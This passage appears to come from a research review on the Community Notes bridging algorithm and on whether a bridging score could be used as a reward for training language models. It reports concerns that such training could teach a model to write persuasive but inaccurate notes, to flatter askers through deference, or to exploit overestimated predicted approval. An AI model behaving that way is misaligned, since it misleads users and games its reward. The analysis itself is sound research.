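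Bertani and colleagues report that displayed notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, while the half-life of reposts on X is about 6 hours. If reposting halved every 6 hours, about 95% of a post's reposts would come before the note. A note that halved the remaining reposts would prevent only 2 or 3% of the total. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, cite research in which posts received about 50% fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it took about 48 hours.

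Bridging causes only part of the delay. A faster rule could shorten the hours spent on rating, but not the hours before anyone writes a note.

### Notes that disappear

X keeps updating a note's score after publishing it, so a note can lose its Helpful status and disappear. Chuai and colleagues followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of them and later withdrew 30.2% of those. The odds of withdrawal were about 18% higher for notes on political posts than for notes on other posts, and about 31% lower for notes on posts about science. The odds were also about 16% lower when the post's author leaned right than when the author leaned left.

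To see what went wrong, the researchers compared ratings from the four hours before each note appeared with those from the four hours after. The number of ratings rose by 90% for notes that X later withdrew, but by only 17% for notes that lasted. Once a note was public, ratings became more favourable among people who had usually agreed with its author and less favourable among those who had usually disagreed.

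The researchers then reran the algorithm without the ratings from people who had usually disagreed with a note's author. Scores rose most for the notes that X had withdrawn. Chuai and colleagues conclude that partisan rating, more than poor quality, leads X to withdraw notes. They add that these raters were negative even about notes that cited high-quality sources.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Leaving out the people most likely to object will usually raise a note's score, whether or not their objections are sound. A note can also misuse a good source. Some withdrawals would happen without any partisanship, because X publishes a note soon after its score passes the threshold, and a score based on few ratings is sometimes too high by chance. Later ratings then lower it.

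It is also unclear whether these withdrawals are failures. If opponents reject a note once they see it, the early score probably overstated the agreement, and withdrawing the note corrects that. But if the opponents are wrong, readers lose an accurate note.

### Errors in simulated data

Nobody knows the true helpfulness of real notes, so the algorithm's mistakes on them are hard to measure. Truong and colleagues therefore ran X's published code on simulated notes and raters. They gave each note a true helpfulness and a viewpoint, and generated the ratings from the same formula the algorithm uses, plus some noise. The algorithm should do well on such data, since all its assumptions hold.

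Bridging did well when 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. It left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. The researchers then copied the pattern of ratings on X, where the typical person rates very few notes. Both error rates rose to 30–40%, even though neither the raters nor the notes were polarised.

The errors grew further under less favourable conditions. When raters differed widely in leniency, the algorithm left more than 80% of the helpful notes unpublished. Almost 80% of the notes it published were unhelpful when the notes were highly polarised. With so few ratings, the algorithm probably treated strong support from one side as general approval.

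Both kinds of error also increased when people preferred to rate notes from their own side, because this left few ratings from opponents. Both decreased when people preferred to rate the other side's notes. Real raters may behave more like this, since Wojcik and colleagues cite evidence that Birdwatch users tended to rate content from the opposing side. Truong and colleagues also found that a small organised group of raters can influence which notes appear.

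Many of the errors were near misses. A note with a true score of 0.39 counted as unhelpful and one with 0.41 as helpful, although readers would hardly notice the difference. In the simulation without polarisation, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones a perfect algorithm would have chosen. The errors had a larger effect on the unpublished notes, which were on average about 53% more helpful than they would have been without errors.

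### Giving better raters more weight

If some raters are more informative than others, giving them more influence could produce reliable scores from fewer ratings. But it is difficult to identify them without penalising people for honest disagreement.

In September 2022, X introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a person's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found signs that this encouraged people to conform. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after 1 October 2022, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The smaller camp's share of raters also fell, from 41.6% to 36.2%.

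The results are consistent with pressure to conform but don't establish it, because the same changes would appear if people had become fairer. Notes also became visible to all American users in early October 2022, which could have changed how people rated them.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are instead of by whether they agree with the result. Their method fits the usual model, measures how far each rater's ratings typically fall from its predictions, and then refits the model with more weight on raters whose ratings fall closer. A rater with a typical error of 0.2 gets four times the weight of one with a typical error of 0.4. A rater who consistently disagrees with the majority can keep full influence, because the model's predictions account for that disagreement.

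On Community Notes data from July 2023 to June 2024, this method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. Most predictions improved, but some large errors remained. Predicting ratings better doesn't necessarily mean the method chooses more accurate notes.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, argue that giving more weight to raters whose ratings are easier to predict favours the wrong people. Partisans who approve of every note from one side are very predictable, as are raters who mark every note Helpful. A thoughtful rater whose views don't fit a single left–right line is harder to predict and so loses influence. In X's data, they found that such weights rose sharply with how extreme a rater's viewpoint was.

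Their alternative gives each rater a sensitivity, which measures how strongly the person's ratings respond to a note's quality:

predicted rating = global average + rater's leniency + (rater's sensitivity × note's quality) + (rater's viewpoint factor × note's viewpoint factor)

The standard model is the special case in which everyone's sensitivity is 1. The new model starts from that value and adjusts it by comparing a person's past ratings, after removing leniency and viewpoint, with the estimated quality of the notes. Suppose that two people rate a new note, and that their adjusted ratings are 0.6 and 0. The standard model would estimate the note's quality as the average, 0.3, if we ignore the penalties. If the first person's sensitivity is 1.4 and the second's is 0.5, the estimate becomes

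(1.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0) / (1.4² + 0.5²) = 0.38

Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election. Sensitivity appears to be a stable trait, at least among active raters. When they split each person's ratings randomly in half and estimated sensitivity from each half, the estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for people with 20 to 50.

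For notes that eventually received many ratings, the new model needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings than the standard one to reach the same accuracy, measured as closeness to each model's own later estimate. That could shorten the delay before a note appears, but a model that quickly settled on the wrong answer would also do well on this measure. Goyal and colleagues therefore created simulated ratings for which they knew the right answer. When 30% of the raters ignored quality, the new model's error was 26% lower than the standard model's. When all raters considered quality, it was only about 6% lower.

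The three approaches treat the same people quite differently.

| Rater | Reward agreement with the result | Weight by predictability | Weight by sensitivity to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Loses influence | Loses influence | Loses influence |
| Always backs their own side | Loses influence when the result goes the other way | Gains influence | Loses influence |
| Judges quality well, but disagrees with the majority on politics | Loses influence on contested notes | Keeps influence if predictable | Keeps influence |
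| Spots errors that most people miss | Loses influence | May lose influence | Loses influence unless others come round |

The last row is the hardest case. Goyal and colleagues point out that an expert would regain influence if later raters recognised the same flaw. If they never did, the model would treat the expert as somebody who can't recognise a good note. The same could happen to people who disagree over something the model doesn't represent, such as trust in institutions. Goyal and colleagues found that the weighting reduced the number of ratings needed by a similar amount when they added a second viewpoint factor, so a system could represent some of this disagreement and still benefit.

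### Did bridging make raters less partisan?

Bridging might also change how contributors behave, since one-sided notes no longer succeed. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before Birdwatch switched to bridging in February 2022 with the seven months after. Twitter had announced the change in a banner on the rating page, so contributors had a reason to adjust. Because the researchers applied the same model to both periods, a difference in the results can't come from the new scoring formula alone.

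Both raters and notes became less clearly divided into two camps. The same pattern appeared in a network of who rated whom. The researchers scored how neatly this network split into two groups that approved of their own members and rejected the others, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is a perfect split. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.65, so disapproval followed party lines less closely, even as the share of mostly negative relationships rose from 32% to 39%.

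The number of people rating notes doubled between the two periods, so newcomers might have caused the division to weaken. Bertani and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis with only those who had rated notes in both periods. The division still weakened, but by less, which suggests that some individuals changed how they rated.

The comparison has no control group, so other events could explain the change. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began four days before the switch. If many of the later notes were about the war, which divides raters mainly along the second axis, raters would have looked less split between left and right even if nobody had become less partisan. Bertani and colleagues did not examine topics, and they say their design can't establish cause.

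Rating Impact can't explain much of the rise in negative ratings, because X introduced it only in September 2022, the last month of the paper's data. The paper suggests it as a possible cause because it rewards raters for matching the final verdict, and finding an obvious flaw is an easy way to do that.

The notes did not clearly improve. Ten people judged the helpfulness of each of 160 notes, half from each period. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers drew the notes at random from all those written, whether or not they had been rated Helpful, so even a clear improvement would have shown that people were writing better notes, not that bridging was choosing better ones.

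### True notes or acceptable notes?

Researchers have shown that bridging is better than the 84% rule at finding notes that both sides accept. Even so, slightly fewer than half of Republicans in the April 2022 survey found the chosen notes helpful. The evidence that bridging finds true notes is weaker and less direct. X displays notes on false posts more often than on true ones, but this depends heavily on which posts people choose to write notes about. A convincing test would have experts judge a random sample of published and unpublished notes without knowing which were which, and none of these studies did that.

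## Can a bridging score be used to train a language model?

A developer could use a bridging score as the reward for training a language model, but no published study has tested this on general chat answers. The closest work concerns models that write Community Notes, where millions of ratings from both camps already exist. The formula behind Community Notes implies that bridging would only partly prevent flattery, because it would remove self-agreement (raters' tendency to prefer answers that match their own views) but reward deference to the asker.

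### Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) makes the closest proposal. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes at X. The paper proposes that language models write notes alongside people, while human raters still decide which notes appear. It suggests that the raters' feedback could also be used to train the models, and calls this Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF).

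In RLCF, a reward model would take a post and a draft note and predict how different types of rater would rate the note. The developer would put those predictions into the Community Notes formula to calculate the note's expected intercept, the part of its rating that doesn't depend on viewpoint. That intercept would be the language model's reward.

Suppose raters on the left have a viewpoint factor of 1, raters on the right have −1, and the global average is 0.5. The reward model predicts that draft D would get an average rating of 0.9 from the left and 0.6 from the right, and that draft E would get 0.8 from both. If we ignore the penalties, the intercept is the midpoint of the two predictions minus the global average. D gets 0.25 and E gets 0.30, so training would make E more likely. With three left-wing raters for every right-wing one, D would have the higher plain average, at 0.825 to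 E's 0.80.

Li and colleagues outlined this method but did not test it, and they warned of two risks. A model trained to maximise helpfulness ratings may learn to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are inaccurate. Raters could find these errors harder to spot as models get better at assembling convincing evidence for nearly any claim. The model might also settle on a single bland style, which they call "optimally inoffensive". They suggest giving some reward for notes with a new style or framing, but leave the right balance as an open research problem.

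### Predicting raters before combining them

Predicting each person's reaction and then combining the predictions is an older idea than RLCF. Bakker and colleagues used it in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) to write statements that a divided group could accept. People wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, then rated statements written by a language model. A reward model learned from these ratings to predict how much a person would agree with a statement, given that person's written opinion.

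For each new group, the system wrote 16 candidate statements, predicted how much each member would agree with each one, combined those predictions into a score for each statement and kept the highest-scoring one. More than 70% of the time, people preferred the results to statements from a model that had only received instructions. The researchers tried several rules for combining the predictions, including an average and a rule that favoured the least satisfied member, and found no clear difference between the rules. They also cautioned that agreement does not make a statement factually correct.

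Michiel Bakker, who led that work, also co-wrote the RLCF proposal and the paper that links the two, *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024). A supernote combines several existing notes on a post into one. The system writes 100 candidates for each post and simulates how a jury of real Community Notes raters would rate each one. For each juror, a neural network predicts the probability of each possible rating from the text of the post and the note and from the juror's leniency and viewpoint factor. The researchers trained the network on 2.1 million ratings. The system then draws each juror's rating at random from those probabilities, because always taking the most likely rating would produce too many Helpful verdicts. Finally, it calculates the intercept that best fits the jury's ratings.

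On posts outside the training data, the simulated jury picked the note with the highest real score 70% of the time, nearly twice the rate for random guessing. In a human test on 100 posts, participants chose the supernote over the best existing note 75.2% of the time. In 61.5% of comparisons, they also rated supernotes more helpful than summaries the same language model wrote without the selection step, so choosing among candidates helped somewhat.

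Both systems used predicted approval to choose among finished texts. RLCF would use it to train the model itself, which makes prediction errors a bigger problem. A model in training can learn to write texts whose approval is overestimated, whereas a system that picks from 100 drafts is affected only by the errors in those drafts' scores.

### Systems built since the proposal

The closest thing to an implementation is the Community Writer, which Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. It belongs to SpaceXAI, which runs X. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that reached Helpful status, while using 22% of ratings.

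One of its two writing models is CN Grok, a version of Grok with extra training on what people had previously found helpful in notes. Another specially trained Grok model predicts whether a draft will reach Helpful status, and the system discards drafts that seem unlikely to. Because that status depends on the bridging algorithm, this filter indirectly favors drafts that both camps would approve of.

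Miller and colleagues do not disclose the reward they used to train CN Grok, so it may or may not be an example of RLCF. Their results cover the whole system, which includes models that pick promising posts and delete notes with poor early ratings, so the contribution of the special training is unknown. Outside developers may find the work hard to repeat because X prohibits them from using its API or content to train a foundation or frontier model.

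X also uses feedback to revise individual notes through Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, in which Grok drafts a note and then rewrites it in response to people's ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes, using the intercept to measure helpfulness. The notes generally improved with revision, especially when suggestions challenged the draft's main claim, but they reached Helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, partly because too few people rated them. Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, described the feature as a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback" (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026). However, the study examined changes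 to the notes' text, not to the model.

Other recent projects resemble RLCF without using a bridging score. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name, but its community feedback consists of citations, which a paper can collect from a single school of thought. *LLUMI* (2026) describes a model trained on upvotes and downvotes in Reddit's mental health communities, which is a form of pooling. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) deals with politics. An AI judge places each answer on a five-point scale of bias, and the reward is 4 for the balanced midpoint, 2 for a slight lean and 1 for a strong one. The reward therefore depends on the AI judge's rating instead of approval from people in both parties.

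### Can a model write text that both camps accept?

A bridging reward would be of little use unless models could write things both camps liked. The best evidence that they can comes from Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). From November 2025 to January 2026, their system published 1,614 notes on X, labelled as AI-written. They compared these with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings in all.

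They sorted raters into three groups by viewpoint factor and calculated the average share of ratings that were Helpful.

| Raters | Notes by the model | Notes by people | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 11.5 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 12.8 |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 5.7 |

All three groups liked the model's notes better, but their advantage among right-leaning raters is less secure than it appears in the table. When the researchers adjusted for how generous each rater was and how good each note was, the model's notes scored about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 among left-leaning and neutral raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. The advantage was also smaller among raters with stronger views. A curve that Li and Bakker fitted to the ratings implies that the advantage disappears at a viewpoint factor of about 0.55 on the right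 and −1.0 on the left, and that raters beyond those points would prefer notes written by people.

Although the model's notes were rated better, X published only 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. The model could only write about posts that enough users had already flagged, so its notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. To make a fairer comparison, the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The model's notes then had an average intercept of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the human notes.

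Raters can give reasons for their ratings, and they were less likely to call the model's notes argumentative or poorly sourced. Among critical ratings, though, about the same share marked the notes as incorrect. The model's notes seem to have appealed to raters more because of their sources and neutral tone than because they had fewer errors, which makes the warning about persuasive but inaccurate notes more relevant.

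The researchers got these results by prompting existing models and did not train one on a bridging reward. Their prompting included an instruction to look for sources from across the political spectrum. Notes are also short factual corrections, which people may find easier to agree on than an answer about what a city should do with its police budget.

### Equal approval compared with the intercept

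For questions of that kind, Stray and colleagues propose a different target called maximum equal approval. For a prompt x, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the average approval that answer y gets from each side of the issue. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other answer raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. The target is

y* = the answer y in P(x) with the smallest |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

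If the frontier is continuous and some answers favour each side, exactly one point on it has equal approval from both sides. The researcher would choose that point whether they measured imbalance as a difference, as a ratio or by the approval of the less satisfied side. With only a few real answers, none may have exactly equal approval, and the researcher could choose different answers depending on the measure.

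The intercept and maximum equal approval can also conflict. In this invented example, the global average is 0.5 and the camps have viewpoint factors of 1 and −1.

| Answer | Left's approval | Right's approval | Intercept | Intercept minus half the size of the viewpoint factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Even | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Nearly even | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

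All three answers are on the frontier, and maximum equal approval picks the even one. The left's approval of that answer is 0.20 lower than its approval of the nearly even answer, while the right's is only 0.01 higher. The intercept ranks the nearly even answer first, but it ranks the divisive answer above the even one because the left's high approval offsets the right's low approval. Community Notes limits this problem with its high threshold and its block on extreme viewpoint factors. A training reward has neither, so a developer would need some other way to discourage divisive answers. Subtracting half the size of an answer's viewpoint factor from the intercept, as in the last column, puts the three in a more sensible order. Subtracting its full size would make the reward depend only on the approval of the less satisfied camp, as in maximin training.

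The two targets also need different data. A developer can calculate intercepts without asking raters about their politics, but needs people who have each rated many of the same items. Maximum equal approval requires raters to state their position on each issue, and enough people on both sides have to rate several answers to the same prompt. Because it only selects the best answer from a set, a developer would have to convert it into a score before using it as a reward.

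An intercept from a single left–right axis works like a plain average on other divides, so on an issue such as the death penalty it would favour the larger side. Maximum equal approval avoids this by defining the sides separately for each issue, but it ignores disagreement within each side and, in its basic form, the size of each side. Neither target accounts for accuracy, and Stray and colleagues restrict maximum equal approval to questions of value.

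### Which bias would bridging remove?

No published study has worked out how a bridging reward would affect the two biases that can teach a model to agree with its users. The argument below is derived from the Community Notes formula using invented numbers, and nobody has tested it.

Self-agreement matches the pattern of the product of the two viewpoint factors, so the algorithm attributes it to viewpoint and leaves it out of the score. Deference raises everyone's ratings of an answer that sides with the asker. In the formula, only the answer's intercept can raise its ratings from both camps, so the score includes deference.

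This example uses the false claim that crime doubled, which is popular with party A. One answer agrees with the claim and the other corrects it. Both start at the global average of 0.5. Self-agreement moves each rating up or down by 0.25, depending on the rater's party. Deference adds 0.05 to the agreeing answer and subtracts 0.05 from the correction. In the last row, raters in both parties also value accuracy, which subtracts 0.10 from the agreeing answer and adds 0.10 to the correction. The last two columns show how far the agreeing answer is ahead of the correction.

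| What affects the ratings | Agreeing answer (A, B) | Correction (A, B) | Lead in plain average, three A raters to one B | Lead in intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Self-agreement and deference | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Self-agreement, deference and accuracy | 0.70, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.80 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

Bridging removes the 0.25 that comes from self-agreement on a lopsided panel but keeps the 0.10 that comes from deference. At a training strength of 5, a lead of 0.10 would raise the model's chance of agreeing from 50% to 62%. The same would happen with false claims popular with party B, so training would make the model more sycophantic toward both parties. Deference is in effect an error that both camps share, so neither comparing the camps nor collecting more ratings can reveal it.

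The bottom row is more encouraging because the correction gets the higher intercept when both camps value accuracy more than they defer to the asker. The false claim still gets the higher plain average on this lopsided panel. Whether a bridging reward produces flattery therefore depends on which shared preference is stronger, accuracy or deference to the asker.

Bridging may also do better than a balanced panel when one party is less partisan than the other. Suppose nobody defers to the asker, but party B's weaker self-agreement produces the same ratings as in the middle row. The algorithm can fit these ratings by giving B's raters a factor of −0.67 instead of −1, with intercepts of zero, or equally well by using factors of 1 and −1 and a lead of 0.10. The penalties would lead to a compromise between the two, so bridging would remove part of a lean that a balanced panel would leave in place.

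If party A's supporters wrote all the prompts, the algorithm could wrongly treat deference as weak partisanship in the same way, and remove some of it. Prompts from both parties prevent this, because B's raters would have to be less partisan than A's on A's prompts and more partisan than A's on B's prompts. Each rater has only one viewpoint factor, which can't change depending on who wrote the prompt.

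A developer could combine bridging with the agreement penalty proposed by Shapira and colleagues, which targets the deference that bridging doesn't remove. Deference would still remain on policy questions, where the penalty is zero.

### Hiding the asker's opinion

An experiment could measure deference by having people rate the same answers with and without the asker's opinion. Researchers would write several pairs of answers about claims popular with each party, with one answer agreeing with the claim and the other correcting it. They would randomly assign raters from both parties to see one of three prompts above each pair: a neutral question, a question from somebody who believes the claim, or a question from somebody who doubts it. The answers would have to make sense after all three prompts, so they couldn't contain phrases such as "you're right".

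The gap between the parties under the neutral prompt would measure self-agreement. The average change in ratings when the asker's opinion appears, with both parties weighted equally, would measure deference. If the intercepts stayed the same under all three prompts, the main worry about a bridging reward would be unfounded. If they moved towards the asker's opinion, the reward would favour flattery.

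Some movement in the ratings could be legitimate, because a good answer to a worried person may differ from a good answer to a neutral question. Including true claims would help to separate legitimate movement from the rest. Raters who only want a correct answer that suits the asker should have no reason to raise their ratings of an answer that endorses a false claim.

The experiment would be affordable. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting an average shift of 0.05 would take about 565 ratings under each prompt, or somewhat more because ratings of the same answer tend to be similar. PARETO's nearly 30,000 readings of AI answers can't be used to answer the question. Stray and colleagues found lower approval for answers to politically charged prompts than to neutral ones, but the answers differed as well as the prompts.

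### A rating table full of gaps

The algorithm needs people from both camps to rate the same answers, which rarely happens in chat training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual method as having a single annotator judge each pair of answers.

Existing datasets with more varied raters don't provide the needed data. Stray and colleagues point out that Community Alignment has no political prompts, and that each PRISM participant wrote their own prompts, so different people did not rate the same answers. In PARETO, about 19 people read each answer, but each participant read only four, so the Community Notes minimum of ten ratings per person would exclude them all. A developer using PARETO would have to use participants' stated positions instead of estimated viewpoint factors.

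A developer could pay to collect the missing ratings. At the price Ali and colleagues paid, ten ratings for each of 10,000 answers would cost about $110,000. A reward model could then learn from these ratings to predict those of other answers, as in RLCF.

Chat data also mostly consist of comparisons, while Community Notes uses ratings on a scale. The formula can be adapted by combining it with the Bradley–Terry model:

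log-odds of preferring answer 1 = (intercept 1 − intercept 2) + rater's viewpoint factor × (factor 1 − factor 2)

The global average and the rater's leniency cancel out because they affect both answers equally. The difference between the intercepts is the log-odds for someone midway between the camps.

This version doesn't record the absolute level of approval, so a developer couldn't tell a pair of answers that both sides like from a pair that both dislike. It may also fail to reward balance. Suppose each side picks its own answer over a balanced one as reliably as it picks the balanced one over the other side's. The three answers then have equal intercepts, and training doesn't make the balanced answer more common.

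The balanced answer scores higher only if people care more about avoiding the other side's answer than about getting their own. For example, left-wing raters might pick the left-wing answer over the balanced one 60% of the time, while right-wing raters pick the balanced one over the left-wing one 80% of the time. The balanced answer's intercept is then about 0.49 higher than the left-wing answer's. PARETO's approval scores suggest that people feel this way on average, but people who only slightly prefer their own side's answer can still choose it nearly every time. If left-wing raters also picked the left-wing answer over the balanced one 80% of the time, the balanced answer's advantage would disappear.

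### Simulated raters

Predicted ratings can fill gaps in the table only if they resemble the ratings real people would give. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution about replacing human raters entirely with a language model that is asked how a conservative or a liberal would rate an answer. Pate, He and colleagues ran four published experiments on political motivated reasoning with ten language models and compared the results with those of the original 8,558 human participants. In one of the original experiments, people read about an energy law, and some expected to justify their party loyalty afterwards.

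The researchers measured how similarly people and models ranked the experimental conditions by average support, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. No model matched people closely in any experiment, and the models' averages ranged from −0.08 to 0.42. Models also judged the strength of political arguments differently from people. The researchers excluded some models from certain comparisons, and one from all four, because those models declined to answer so often.

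This evidence is indirect. Pate and colleagues mostly tested models without asking them to play a particular kind of person, although a smaller test with demographic descriptions gave a similar result. None of the models had been trained on ratings from the people they were supposed to match. The Supernotes predictor had been, and it did much better, but it was tested on notes rather than chat answers.

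Prediction errors matter most when they affect one camp more than the other. Suppose real conservatives would rate a left-wing answer at 0.3 but simulated ones rate it at 0.6. The answer's intercept then rises by 0.15, and training brings back the political lean that bridging was supposed to remove. A developer would need to keep showing the model's newest answers to real raters from both camps, since the model may have changed in ways that make the predictions less accurate.

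### The same mathematics for personalisation

Developers already use a similar factorisation for nearly the opposite purpose. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few base rewards that all users share:

user's reward = weight 1 × base reward 1 + weight 2 × base reward 2 + …

The method learns the base rewards from comparisons by many identified users, with several users judging each pair of answers. It then estimates a new user's weights on those rewards using 10 to 20 well-chosen questions. In a test, real users preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

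The comparison formula for bridging is a special case with two base rewards. One is the intercept, which has a weight of 1 for every user. The other is the answer's viewpoint factor, weighted by the user's own factor. A bridging reward keeps only the intercept, while a personalised reward keeps both terms.

Shenfeld and colleagues did not study politics. If answers about the police budget had average approval scores like PARETO's, the intercept would favour the balanced answer for everyone, while the personalised reward would favour each camp's own answer.

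## When is approval from both sides the wrong target?

Approval from both sides is the wrong target when a question has a correct answer that one side tends to reject. This target is easier to defend on questions of value, which have no correct answer in that sense. Even there, critics object that it protects the status quo, gives weak views too much credit and leaves out people who belong to neither main camp.

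### A correct answer that one side dislikes

Suppose a user asks whether violent crime rose in their city last year. It fell, but party B's members are more likely than party A's to believe it rose. The model could say plainly that crime fell. It could give a vague answer, such as that crime is hard to measure and people experience it differently. Or it could say, falsely, that crime rose. The approval scores below are invented.

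| Answer | Party A | Party B | Average | Gap between parties | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Vague | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| False | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

All three answers are on the Pareto frontier because none has higher approval than another from both parties. The correct answer has the highest average approval, but maximum equal approval selects the vague answer because it has the smallest gap between the parties, and maximin selects it too. Subtracting half the size of the viewpoint factor from the intercept kept divisive answers from winning on the police budget, but here it also favours the vague answer, by about 0.11 to 0.03.

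Averaging picks the true answer here only because the panel is evenly split and party A feels strongly. If party B made up more than about 56% of the panel, the vague answer would have the highest average, and above about 64% the false one would. Maximum equal approval never picks the false answer from these three, whatever the panel's make-up. But if the model had not written the vague answer, the true and false answers would tie under this rule, since both have a gap of 0.50.

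Vague answers may be less popular than they are in this example. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that ambiguity helps people agree in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They counted a policy statement as ambiguous if raters disagreed about which concrete actions it allowed. They examined statements from four public consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria, each with two opposing groups of participants. Ambiguous statements did not reliably get more support from the less favourable group. In a separate British experiment on AI-written statements of common ground, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while disagreement hardly changed.

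If vagueness worked the same way on factual questions, it would lower party A's approval to 0.65 and leave party B's at 0.40, so the vague answer would drop off the frontier. But Dong and colleagues studied policy proposals, not factual answers, and they used language models to simulate the raters who scored ambiguity. Their results are also averages, so a few vague answers might still appeal to both parties, and training would tend to favor those answers.

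### Would opposing sides demand accuracy?

Stray and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests by asking only about values. In an appendix, they conjecture that maximum equal approval would also encourage accuracy on disputed facts. They expect people to mark down weak arguments for their own side and misleading arguments for the other, so an answer would have to satisfy critics from both sides. They also suspect that most disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. They leave testing the conjecture to future work.

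In the crime example, suppose party A's members resented the evasion so much that their approval of the vague answer fell to 0.35. Maximin would switch to the correct answer, but maximum equal approval would still pick the vague one, because the gap between the parties' approval is 0.25 for the vague answer and 0.50 for the correct one.

Party B's approval of the correct answer would have to rise as well. It might rise from 0.40 to 0.60 if the answer cited sources that B's members trust. The correct answer would then match the vague one with party B and beat it with party A, so maximum equal approval would choose the correct answer. The conjecture therefore depends on whether a model can write true answers that doubters accept. Experiments by He and colleagues give some reason for optimism, because fact-checks mostly worked even on users from the other side. However, the experiments measured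 trust in headlines, not approval of a chatbot's answers.

### Three roles for a rater

Whether raters' approval should decide a question depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgement by deciding each case as the designers would if they had time. They can give evidence about a fact or about what the public thinks. Or they can use their authority as members of the public to settle a question on which reasonable people disagree. Each role calls for different raters and a different way of combining their ratings.

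| Rater's role | Who should rate | How to combine the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | One verdict per item, which the designers can overrule |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | One verdict per item, usually the majority's |
| Give evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | The share of raters who hold each view |
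| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point and possibly extra weight for minorities |

The case for majority voting on facts comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. If 25 raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. But if a popular false belief lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only about 15% of the time, and adding raters makes the result worse.

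Coyne argues that some combinations of rater roles are incoherent. In its 2022 InstructGPT project, OpenAI said it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences, and it tended to reject raters who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Selecting raters this way makes sense if their role is to extend the designers' judgement, but a company that did so could not also claim that the public had approved its model's politics.

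Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own raters and rules. This matters for political prompts, which often raise several kinds of question at once. An answer about the police budget might say that crime fell and argue for and against moving money elsewhere, all in a friendly tone. Knowledgeable raters could check the crime figure, a representative panel could judge whether the answer treats both policies fairly, and the developer could decide the tone. If raters only say which answer they prefer, a partisan can reject an answer with a correct crime figure because of the policy argument next to it.

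Checking accuracy separately would remove the false answer in the crime example but not the vague one, which contains nothing false. To remove the vague one, the developer would also have to score whether an answer addresses the question. Coyne leaves open how much each dimension should count.

People can disagree about where to draw the line between facts and politics. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. He acknowledges that the question has a factual answer, but gives that choice to raters acting with authority, because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A representative panel could then legitimately choose refusal, which is similar to choosing the vague answer about crime.

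### Ratings without a settled opinion

All these ways of combining ratings assume that the ratings are meaningful, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings may not reflect a stable preference. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. People often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

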